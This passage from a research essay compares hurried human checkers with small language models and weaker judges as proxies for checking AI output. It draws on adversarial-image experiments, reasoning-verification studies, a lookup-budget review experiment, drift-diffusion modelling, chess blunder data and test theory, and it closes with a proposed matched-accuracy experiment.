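Any pattern laid over a photograph makes it harder to recognize, so a rise in human errors wouldn't show that people and machines share a weakness. As a control, the researchers turned each pattern upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped pattern is just as strong and has the same texture, but it no longer lines up with the animal's outline. It changed the two test classifiers' answers on at most 1.5% of images. If the original pattern caused human errors only by making the photograph less clear, the flipped pattern should have caused just as many.

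| Images | People tested | Less accurate with pattern than on clean images | Less accurate with pattern than with flipped pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Most people did worse with the original pattern. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), a team that included all the original researchers, later estimated in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the original pattern raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped one.

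The flipped control rules out general damage to the image as the cause of the errors, but a pattern that lines up with the photograph could still cover the details that matter most, such as the shape of an ear. People would then make more errors without being drawn towards the machine's answer. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added a condition with no right option. For example, they might alter an airplane so that a classifier would label it a dog, then ask people whether it was a cat or a dog. Hiding parts of an airplane gives people no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". People chose the pattern's target label significantly more than half the time in all three groups of images.

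This is good evidence that people erred in the same direction as the machine. The bias was significant among people's faster answers but not among their slowest ones. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered quickly when the pattern had made them confident. Because people chose their own speed, the difference doesn't show that extra time let them correct a first impression.

### Was the deadline needed?

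Elsayed and colleagues wrote that their patterns generally did not change what people saw when viewing time was unlimited. Their evidence was informal. They emailed 13 participants about an image of a spider that hurried viewers had often taken for a snake, and invited readers to look at the printed examples.

Veerabadran and colleagues later ran a proper test with no time limit, in which 50 people classified cats and dogs. The participants made errors on 13.5% of images with the original pattern and 8.9% of the control images. This 4.6-point gap falls inside the range found with a 63-millisecond glimpse. The comparison is rough because the untimed test used different people and only one pair of animals, but it gives little reason to think that the deadline produced most of the effect. The researchers take the result as a sign that strong patterns may simply hide useful details, which a longer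 look can't bring back.

They then ran three experiments with much fainter patterns and no time limit, each with about 390 people. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a named object. In the most convincing of the three, the researchers altered one version towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". They sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the cleaner image. Participants agreed with the machine 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

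People therefore didn't need a deadline to show the shared sensitivity. When they have time to look, they normally rely on the obvious content of a photograph, which hides any small effect of the pattern. A short exposure weakens the influence of that content, and the content doesn't help people choose between two versions of the same omelet. Both methods can get this result without making a person process images like a simple neural network.

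### How closely the errors match

The shared sensitivity was also small. With the faintest patterns, people in the cat-or-truck type of experiment agreed with the machine 52% of the time, while a classifier that hadn't been used to make the patterns agreed with it 85.3% of the time. Across individual images, the correlation between how much a pattern swayed people and how much it swayed such a classifier was 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. These figures are probably a little low because the human averages for single images are noisy. Even so, someone who knew which images misled the machine could predict only very roughly which would mislead people.

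The choice of machine may matter too. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two classifiers with different designs but nearly equal accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%). When people had to choose between an image altered against one classifier and an image altered against the other, they clearly favored images altered against the classifier that relied more on shapes. When each classifier was tested separately, people followed its patterns 51.5% of the time for one and 52.5% for the other, a difference that could be chance. A machine that matches people's average accuracy may therefore still be the wrong one to compare them with.

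The way researchers count agreement can make it look much stronger than it is. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* argues that people can anticipate how machines will label even strange images designed to fool the machines. In two of its experiments, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, and about nine in ten people matched the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed the data and pointed out that two matches out of 48 were enough to count as above chance. On average, people matched the machine on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half.

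Dujmović and colleagues also showed that people's agreement with the machine depends on which wrong answers they can choose from. The machine labeled one image, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. People who had to choose between "volcano" and three random labels could often guess what the machine had said. They found it much harder when the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can also contain a glowing curve. Over ten such images, agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with tempting ones, where random guessing would give 25%. The researchers conclude that people were making educated guesses from superficial features.

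### Giving small models part of the reasoning

With text, a small language model can take the place of the image classifier. Roytburg and colleagues tested two small models, with about 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They took correct reasoning from 12 stronger models, cut each piece after every third sentence, and had the small models finish the problems from the opening portions.

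Each stronger model has a curve that plots the small models' accuracy against the share of its reasoning they received. The usefulness score is the curve's average height, so reasoning scores well if even its early parts help. The 12 models ranked similarly whichever small model read the reasoning.

This curve's horizontal axis shows the *share* of the text, while a deadline limits the *amount*, so the curve doesn't show how accuracy changes with reading time. Among the stronger models, OpenReasoning-32B wrote an average of 5,716 tokens and Gemma-3-12B wrote 686. An average reader gets through 179 words in 45 seconds, which is very roughly 235 tokens. That is a third of Gemma's typical reasoning and 4% of OpenReasoning's. OpenReasoning ranked second for usefulness to small models and Gemma seventh, yet a person with 45 seconds might easily get more from Gemma. To predict how hurried people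 would do, researchers would need to plot the small models' accuracy against the number of words those models received.

Small models may also benefit from text that people can't follow at all. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes earlier work in which models did considerably worse after a researcher removed the illegible parts of their reasoning.

Roytburg and colleagues also ran a test closer to checking, in which small models judged whether a complete piece of reasoning was fully correct. Some of the faulty reasoning contained natural mistakes, and some contained a mistake that a stronger model had planted. The table shows, for one 3.8-billion-parameter judge, how strongly the usefulness of a model's reasoning correlated with two measures of how well the judge checked it.

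| Questions and mistakes | Share of rejections that were justified | Share of mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, planted | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics, natural | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Logic, planted | 0.82 | −0.32 (not significant) |

On the science questions, no relation remained once the researchers controlled for length. They suggest the small judges lacked the facts. On the logic questions, when the reasoning was more useful, the judge's objections were more reliable, but it didn't catch more mistakes, so the false acceptance rate didn't improve. These are correlations across a dozen models at most, and something else about the models could explain them. They also use averages over many problems, and no people took part.

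### People and small models on the same answers

*Justified or Just Convincing?* tested people and models on the same 40 AI answers to competition-level mathematics problems, half of them correct. The 19 students each judged 16 answers, half with the AI's explanation. The three-minute limit was only a warning, and the software cut students off at four minutes. The average session lasted 27 minutes and had 17 questions, including an attention check, so students typically spent about a minute and a half on each question and the limit probably seldom stopped them.

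Three small commercial models judged the same answers, either immediately or after writing up to 256 tokens of reasoning. An immediate verdict is perhaps a language model's closest equivalent to judging under a short deadline.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. But two judges who are usually right will agree often even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Suppose that on a balanced set one judge has accuracy *a* and the other *b*, that each is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Then

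kappa = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

The last column of the table comes from this formula.

| What the judges saw | Models' verdict | Model accuracy | Student accuracy | Kappa | Kappa if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | immediate | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Answer only | after reasoning | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Answer and explanation | immediate | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
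| Answer and explanation | after reasoning | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The researchers conclude that models approximate people when the two have similar ability. In the second row, the models and students were right almost equally often, but the kappa of 0.48 is what unrelated mistakes would produce. If the mistakes had overlapped as much as the averages allow, kappa would have been about 0.97. Students would also disagree with one another, so a figure that high is not a realistic expectation, but there is very little sign of overlap.

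For the first row, the researchers had chosen problems so that immediate verdicts would be wrong about half the time. If the problems with wrong verdicts also misled people, students should have made most of their mistakes on them. Judging by the kappa, students seem to have found them no harder, on average, than the rest.

Only the third row shows more agreement than we would expect if the mistakes were unrelated. This might be because a plausible explanation could mislead both a student and a model that doesn't stop to reason. But the students made only about 150 judgments with explanations, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

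The researchers used models in place of people for the rest of the paper. They found, for example, that a stage of preference training made one model's wrong answers to grade-school problems harder to catch. Among the wrong answers that the judges had accepted without an explanation, the share they rejected after reading one fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Wen and colleagues found a similar change with human evaluators, so this kind of average may well carry over to people. But the kappas give no reason to think that people would accept and reject the same individual wrong answers as the models.

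### A capable reviewer with a few lookups

A hurried person can't look at everything, which is a different problem from a small model's lack of skill. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gave a capable model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the hurried person's problem. The model reviewed short financial briefs that each contained nine figures about three companies. Each faulty draft had one wrong figure. The model was allowed zero, one, three or nine lookups, each showing one line of a company's official filing. Nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief.

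With 25 faulty drafts at each budget, the reviewer corrected 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the errors as the lookup budget increased. The first lookup raised the correction rate by 32 percentage points, and each later one raised it by about eight or nine. A random lookup would have found a line that exposed the error only about 15% of the time, so the reviewer evidently used its first lookup on a figure that already seemed suspicious.

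Some errors look more suspicious than others. When the wrong figure belonged to another company in the same brief, the same number appeared twice in the draft, so a reader could notice the repetition before looking anything up. The reviewer corrected 89% of these errors, combining all budgets from one to nine lookups. For other kinds of error, such as swapped digits or a figure from an earlier period, it corrected between 44% and 67%.

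Those percentages understate the effect of a small budget because they include the reviews with nine lookups, which caught everything. If each kind of error was spread evenly over the three budgets, reviewers with one or three lookups corrected about 84% of the repeated figures and between 16% and 50% of the others. There were few drafts, so the exact rates don't mean much, but the large gap has an obvious cause. A judge with a capped budget catches errors that are visible in the draft and misses more of those that can be found only by looking something up.

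Lijo collected no data on people, but in the public experiment with AI-generated images, extra viewing time also helped more with some kinds of flaw than with others.

In another of Lijo's experiments, the reviewer could use as many lookups as it wanted. When the instructions correctly said that 30% of drafts contained an error, the reviewer caught every error. When the instructions said 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A third group got the 3% figure with a warning to treat it as unverified, which hardly helped. Across all three groups, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it, and the 16 errors it missed were all in reviews where it looked up no such line. More lookups would have fixed all 16, but they wouldn't help a judge that didn't know how to calculate an operating margin.

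### Similar averages and shared mistakes

Most of the evidence linking hurried people to small language models concerns averages. Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model to write solutions that suit a small verifier also raised hurried people's average accuracy, but they didn't report whether the people and the verifier accepted the same wrong solutions. Evidence that both misjudge the same items would better support using one as a proxy for the other.

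In the image experiments, people and weaker machines shared slightly more mistakes than chance would produce, whether or not the people had a deadline. *Justified or Just Convincing?* allows the same comparison for mathematics, though its students were barely hurried, and the agreement it reports is about what unrelated mistakes would produce. An experimenter can therefore reasonably use a small model to guess which of two formats hurried people will check more accurately, and then test the guess on people, but the errors the model missed would be a poor guide to which errors people will miss.

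## Less time compared with less skill: a model and evidence from chess

Less time and less skill can lower a checker's average accuracy by the same amount. The drift-diffusion model, which van Rossum used to analyze AI advice, helps show when they would also produce the same errors. In the model, a checker adds up noisy evidence, starting from zero, and the total moves towards the right verdict at an average rate of *v*, called the drift. She gives the right verdict if the total reaches *a* and the wrong one if it reaches −*a*.

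The drift depends on how much the checker learns from each moment of looking, so it is higher for skilled people and clear answers. The boundary *a* represents how cautious she is, and it is lower when she is hurried. *Speed versus accuracy instructions in the response time concealed information test* describes the boundary as a compromise between saving time on gathering evidence and being sure.

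If the noise has a variance of one per unit of time and the checker starts with no leaning,

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Checker | Drift *v* | Boundary *a* | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, unhurried | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Able, hurried | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
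| Weaker, unhurried | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |

Halving either number lowers accuracy to 73%, so the hurried expert and the weaker judge are equally accurate. We can still tell them apart by their times, because the weaker judge takes four times as long.

The same ratio appears if the experimenter stops everyone after a time *T* and asks for whichever verdict the evidence favors. Accuracy is then Φ(*v*√*T*), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a percentage. When *v* and *T* are both 1, accuracy is 84%. Either halving the drift or cutting the time to a quarter lowers it to 69%.

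Accuracy depends only on the product of *a* and *v*. If the weaker judge's drift is half the expert's on *every* solution, halving the expert's boundary makes the two equally likely to judge each one correctly. So in the model, hurried experts make the same errors as weak judges if lack of skill slows people down by the same factor on everything they check.

### Errors that extra time won't catch

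Real gaps in knowledge are rarely this even. If a proof misapplies a theorem that the checker has never seen, nothing she reads gives her evidence about whether that step is correct. Her drift is therefore zero, and she judges the step no better after an hour than after a minute.

Some errors look right to the person checking them. A car that travels the first half of a route at 30 miles per hour and the second half at 60 averages 40, because it spends twice as long on the slow half. If a solution gives the average as 45, a checker who believes that speeds can simply be averaged will recalculate, get 45 and become more confident that the solution is right. Her drift is negative, so more time makes her more likely to accept the error.

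| Drift on an incorrect solution | Caught with *a* = 0.5 | Caught with *a* = 1 | Caught with *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 27% | 12% |

The 50% in the third row assumes the checker starts with no leaning. If she starts halfway between neutral and "correct", she accepts 75% of the errors on which her drift is zero, however cautious she is.

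A deadline can't turn a positive drift into a negative one. Giving an able checker less time moves her towards guessing, or towards whatever answer she already leans to, but it doesn't give her a misconception about average speeds. Matching a hurried expert to a weaker judge on average accuracy would hide this difference. The expert might catch 73% of every kind of error, while the weaker judge catches 96% of the errors he understands and, by guessing, 50% of the rest. If the two groups of errors are equally common, he also averages 73%.

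The model has limits when a task lasts minutes, because researchers mostly use it for decisions of about a second, in which every moment offers similar evidence. Someone reading a solution may learn nothing for 40 seconds and then reach the one line that shows whether it is correct. She may also change her method partway through or lower her standard as the deadline approaches, so *v* and *a* are no longer constant. The model is therefore more useful here for describing what limited time and limited skill have in common than for predicting anyone's score after 45 seconds.

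### Grandmasters with less time

Chess is useful for comparing haste with lack of skill because game records contain the players' ratings, the time limits and every move, and a computer can judge the moves. A player's Elo rating is based on their results. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess*, describes 1000 as a bright beginner, 1600 as a good club player, 2200 as a master and 2800 as world championship standard.

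Chabris and Hearst (2003) studied six years of a tournament in Monaco where top grandmasters played rapid games, averaging less than 30 seconds per move. They compared these with slower games between the same players, at about three minutes per move. A move counted as a blunder if a strong chess program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best available move. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the rapid ones, a statistically significant difference.

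Chabris and Hearst called the loss substantial. Gobet replied in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that players who lost more than five sixths of their time made only 36.5% more blunders, or fewer than two extra blunders per thousand moves. He also objected to the statistical test, since one blunder can lead to another and a few players may have made most of them. He argued that nobody could tell whether the increase was large without knowing how often weaker players blunder.

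ChessBase's *Grandmaster blunders*, an analysis of games from 2014, found that gaining 600 rating points halves the number of blunders a player makes. By that rough measure, 36.5% more blunders corresponds to losing 600 × log₂(1.365), or about 270 points. The two blunder counts come from different programs and different games, so the true figure could easily be 100 points higher or lower. But a loss of about 270 points would still leave a typical Monaco player above ordinary master level and far stronger than a good club player.

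Game results give a smaller estimate than blunder counts do. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) examined Garry Kasparov's matches against several strong opponents at once, which left him much less time per move. His rated skill was only slightly lower than in tournaments, by about 100 points, though critics pointed out that this drop would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth. The two measures can differ because opponents don't punish every blunder, and because blunder counts miss the small errors that Gobet thinks decide most top-level games.

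The count also depends on the program used to check the games. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked the same Monaco games with a newer program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves in the rapid games. In the tournaments of 2002 to 2007, the rate was 5.84. They attribute the improvement mainly to practice, because organizers around the world had shortened normal games from about seven hours to four and players had adjusted. Ratings had also risen by roughly 70 points, which by ChessBase's yardstick would remove about 8% of the blunders. That is less than half of the 19% fall, so practice at playing quickly may well have mattered.

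### Does speed flatten differences in skill?

In blitz chess, each player has five minutes for the whole game, or about 7.5 seconds per move, which is less than 5% of the normal time. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, analyzed three samples of blitz tournaments and found that blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9. Burns concluded that much of chess skill lies in fast processes, such as recognizing patterns. He also found that blitz narrowed the differences between players, but less so among stronger players.

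Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, drew a different conclusion. They examined games between players of various strengths on an internet server and, separately, world championship matches. In both, skill differences predicted results less well as time limits tightened. They inferred that slow processes, such as calculating ahead, are at least as important to strong players as to weak ones.

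The two sets of results are mostly compatible, because a correlation measures whether players keep their order, not how far apart they are. If players rated 2000, 2200 and 2400 perform in blitz like players rated 2100, 2200 and 2300, the correlation is perfect even though the gaps have halved. The results do disagree about whether the very best players lose less of their advantage, as Burns found, or are no exception, as van Harreveld and colleagues found. A world championship match is between two of the best players, so its result is a noisy measure of either one's skill, and neither study settles the question.

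### Positions with known answers

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, avoided relying on imperfect chess programs by using only positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have fully worked out the result of best play. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a certain win into a draw or loss, or a certain draw into a loss. They collected 24.6 million decisions from an amateur chess server and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players.

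The difficulty of the position, measured as the share of legal moves that were blunders, mattered most. Raising that share by 20 percentage points increased errors more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of legal moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were.

In the amateur games studied, where each player had three minutes in total, the blunder rate rose steeply as the clock approached zero but hardly changed when a player had more than about ten seconds left. On a set with equal numbers of blunders and sound moves, a program predicted 75% correctly from measures of difficulty, 55% from the players' ratings and 53% from the time remaining. Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty didn't improve the predictions.

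When the researchers compared decisions within each of 25 common positions, players' ratings predicted 62% of the outcomes correctly and the time remaining predicted 54%. This doesn't prove that skill matters more than time in general. All the games were very fast, and the time remaining wasn't randomly assigned, so a player with five seconds left may already have been struggling.

Extra time reduced errors proportionally more for higher-rated players and in easier positions. The drift-diffusion model predicts both effects. When the boundary rises from 0.5 to 1, the error rate falls from 27% to 12% for a checker with a drift of 1, but only from 38% to 27% for one with a drift of 0.5. This implies that a shortage of time reduces stronger players' advantage, which supports van Harreveld and colleagues, at least for amateurs.

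Players who spent longer on a move also blundered more often, even in the same position with similar time remaining. This contradicts the simplest version of the model, in which every player has the same drift in a given position, so right and wrong decisions take equally long. More likely, some players recognized the position and moved at once, while others didn't know what to do. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2022), who connect the drift-diffusion model with complex decisions made under time pressure, still consider it an open question whether slow or fast decisions are better. The chess result gives experimenters another reason not to treat a long checking time as evidence of careful checking.

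### Do hurried strong players err like slower weak ones?

We can't answer this from the averages, and there is little other evidence. The Psychologist notes that researchers have done relatively little work on chess errors.

Some evidence suggests that haste leaves a strong player's knowledge intact. According to Gobet, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot observed that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. A deadline short enough to lower Euwe's average performance to the amateur's would leave him hardly any time to look at the board, and it is hard to believe that the two would then make the same mistakes.

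By contrast, *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (2022) reports that less skilled players had more trouble with tactics (short sequences of forcing moves) than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. This fits the idea that haste and low skill both mainly impair calculation, but the finding is about weaker players in a hurry, not strong players in a hurry.

Anderson and colleagues found positions that would make a sharper test of whether haste simply removes skill. In most common positions, stronger players blundered less, but in several the blunder rate was about the same at every rating, and in some it rose with rating. The stronger players had a certain win and the worst possible outcome was a draw, so they weren't giving up the win on purpose as part of a longer plan. In the positions where the blunder rate rose with rating, a strong player with less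 time should do better if haste simply removes skill, and worse if it adds errors of its own. Anderson and colleagues didn't report this comparison, but their data record the time remaining, so someone could make it.

Regan's model could also test whether haste is equivalent to a lower rating. It describes a player with separate numbers for strategic judgment, consistency in tactically dangerous positions and depth of thinking. Regan fitted these to slow games played between 2010 and 2019, at rating levels from 1025 to 2825. If haste is equivalent to a lower rating, the numbers that fit a grandmaster's rapid games should also fit some weaker player's slow games. If the rapid games instead showed normal strategic judgment and much poorer tactical consistency, haste and weakness would affect play differently even though they lower performance by the same number of rating points.

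Both tests concern choosing a move, which is a different task from checking someone else's work. Anderson and colleagues came closer to checking with an online quiz, in which 720 chess enthusiasts saw two positions and guessed in which one the player had blundered. They were only moderately good at this, guessing correctly 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the researchers' program, which relied mostly on the share of available moves that were bad.

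### Speed and ability in test theory

Psychologists who design tests have met the same problem. Goldhammer (2015), in *Measuring ability, speed, or both*, distinguishes ability tests, which ask difficult questions, from speed tests, which ask people to answer very easy questions quickly. By that standard, the 45-second test of grade-school mathematics is closer to a speed test, while a weak judge facing a proof he can't follow is taking an ability test.

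Testers impose time limits to keep differences in how cautious people are from affecting their scores. In *Controlling individuals' time spent on task in speeded performance measures*, Goldhammer and Kröhne (2014) gave 205 high school students two simple tasks, recognizing words and telling figures apart, first with no time limit and then with several different limits. Shorter limits lowered the students' average ability scores and brought the scores closer together, as fast chess narrows the differences between players. Students who did well under one limit usually did well under the others, but scores without a limit were only weakly related to scores with one.

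In *Controlling speed in component skills of reading*, Goldhammer, Kroehne and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 888 students aged about 16. The students decided whether strings of letters were real words and whether sentences such as "Snails are fast" were true. In the timed version, a tone signaled when to answer.

| Share of the variation in timed ability explained by | Words | Sentences |
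|---|---|---|
| Ability without a limit | 29% | 37% |
| Speed without a limit | 1% | 0% |
| Both together | 44% | 52% |

The researchers link timed ability to drift, and the choice between speed and accuracy to caution. Speed alone explains almost none of the variation in timed ability, because a fast student may be either efficient or careless. Speed helps distinguish the two once untimed ability is also known. Even then, speed and untimed ability together leave about half of the variation in timed ability unexplained, so an experimenter can't work out from someone's unhurried score how well that person will check under a deadline.

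When the students took longer than expected over a string that wasn't a word, they were more likely to be right, while for real words they tended to be less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that experienced readers recognize words automatically but have to think in order to reject a non-word. If checking works similarly, a deadline should harm rejections more than acceptances.

A deadline doesn't hold people's speed completely constant. *Can Response Speed Be Fixed Experimentally* (2015), a published reply to Goldhammer, welcomed the use of experiments but questioned whether time limits can fix speed. Goldhammer and colleagues accept that some people may finish early and wait for the tone while others run out of time and guess. In their study, students answered within the permitted 0.3 seconds on 66% of the word items and 58% of the sentences.

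### The matched-accuracy comparison

With AI answers, experimenters can observe the kinds of error directly instead of inferring them from averages. They can give skilled checkers little time and less skilled checkers plenty, adjust the conditions until both groups are equally accurate, and then compare which answers each group gets wrong.

The full design crosses skill, time and format. Able and weaker people check the same solutions, with or without a short time limit, as plain prose or as a diagram, which makes eight groups. The able people without a limit are the untimed reference. Comparing the weaker people with and without a limit shows which errors extra time helps them catch.

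The experimenter first has to find the time limit that makes the two main groups equally accurate. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* describes a method that Draheim and colleagues used in tests of attention. They shortened a person's deadline whenever at least 15 of the last 16 answers were right and lengthened it otherwise. To match weaker checkers who are right 73% of the time, an experimenter could shorten the limit after 12 or more right answers out of 16. The comparison should then use a fixed limit and new solutions, since a group that reached 73% partly by luck will not stay at 73%. The two groups should also have the same false acceptance rate, because otherwise one may just be more willing to say "correct".

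If the experimenter finds the time limit using plain prose and keeps it for the diagram, the results show whether the diagram helps both groups equally. Finding a new limit for the diagram would force the two groups' averages to match and hide any difference in how much it helps them. A new limit is still worth finding as an additional step, because comparing errors within the diagram format requires equal averages there too.

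For each incorrect solution, the experimenter then counts how many people in each group accepted it and calculates the correlation between the groups. The right standard for this correlation is each group's agreement with itself, which the experimenter can measure by splitting the group at random. A positive correlation isn't enough, because the difficulty of the position outweighed both skill and time in chess, and if the same is true of checking, almost any two groups will make more mistakes on the harder solutions. A correlation of 1 is too much to expect, since even two groups of hurried experts wouldn't agree perfectly.

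In this invented example, 40 able people who are rushed and 40 weaker people who are not judge six incorrect solutions. Each group is split into two halves of 20, and the table shows how many people in each half accept each solution.

| Incorrect solution | Hurried, first half | Hurried, second half | Weaker, first half | Weaker, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Glaring arithmetic mistake | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
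| 2. Answer in the wrong units | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3. Small slip in the last line | 16 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 4. Averages two speeds | 4 | 7 | 16 | 13 |
| 5. Omits an unusual case | 12 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| 6. Misreads a condition | 10 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The correlation is 0.80 between the two hurried halves and 0.87 between the two weaker halves, but it averages only 0.29 between a hurried half and a weaker half. Dividing that average by the geometric mean of the two within-group correlations, √(0.80 × 0.87) ≈ 0.83, gives 0.34. If the two groups made the same errors apart from chance, the result would be close to 1.

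The remaining agreement comes from solutions 1 and 2, which hardly anyone accepts, and solutions 5 and 6, which many people in both groups wrongly accept. The groups differ on solutions 3 and 4. An experimenter who used the hurried people to predict which errors weak judges miss would worry about slips in the last line and overlook the mistaken average.

Six solutions are far too few for a real study. With 100 incorrect solutions, chance would typically move a correlation of 0.29 by about 0.09 in either direction. Having ten people from each main group judge 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions in each of two formats would take 8,000 judgments, about half as many as Kirchner and colleagues collected. Including the other four groups would double the 8,000.

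The group of weaker people with a short limit can then help explain a result like solution 4. If weaker people accept the solution less often when they have more time, they can find the error, but slowly, and a deadline on experts may imitate them reasonably well. If extra time makes no difference, their drift is probably zero, as it is for a programmer whose own tests can never reveal a fault. If they accept it more often after thinking longer, they are working from a mistaken idea, and a time limit won't give that idea to experts who know it is wrong.
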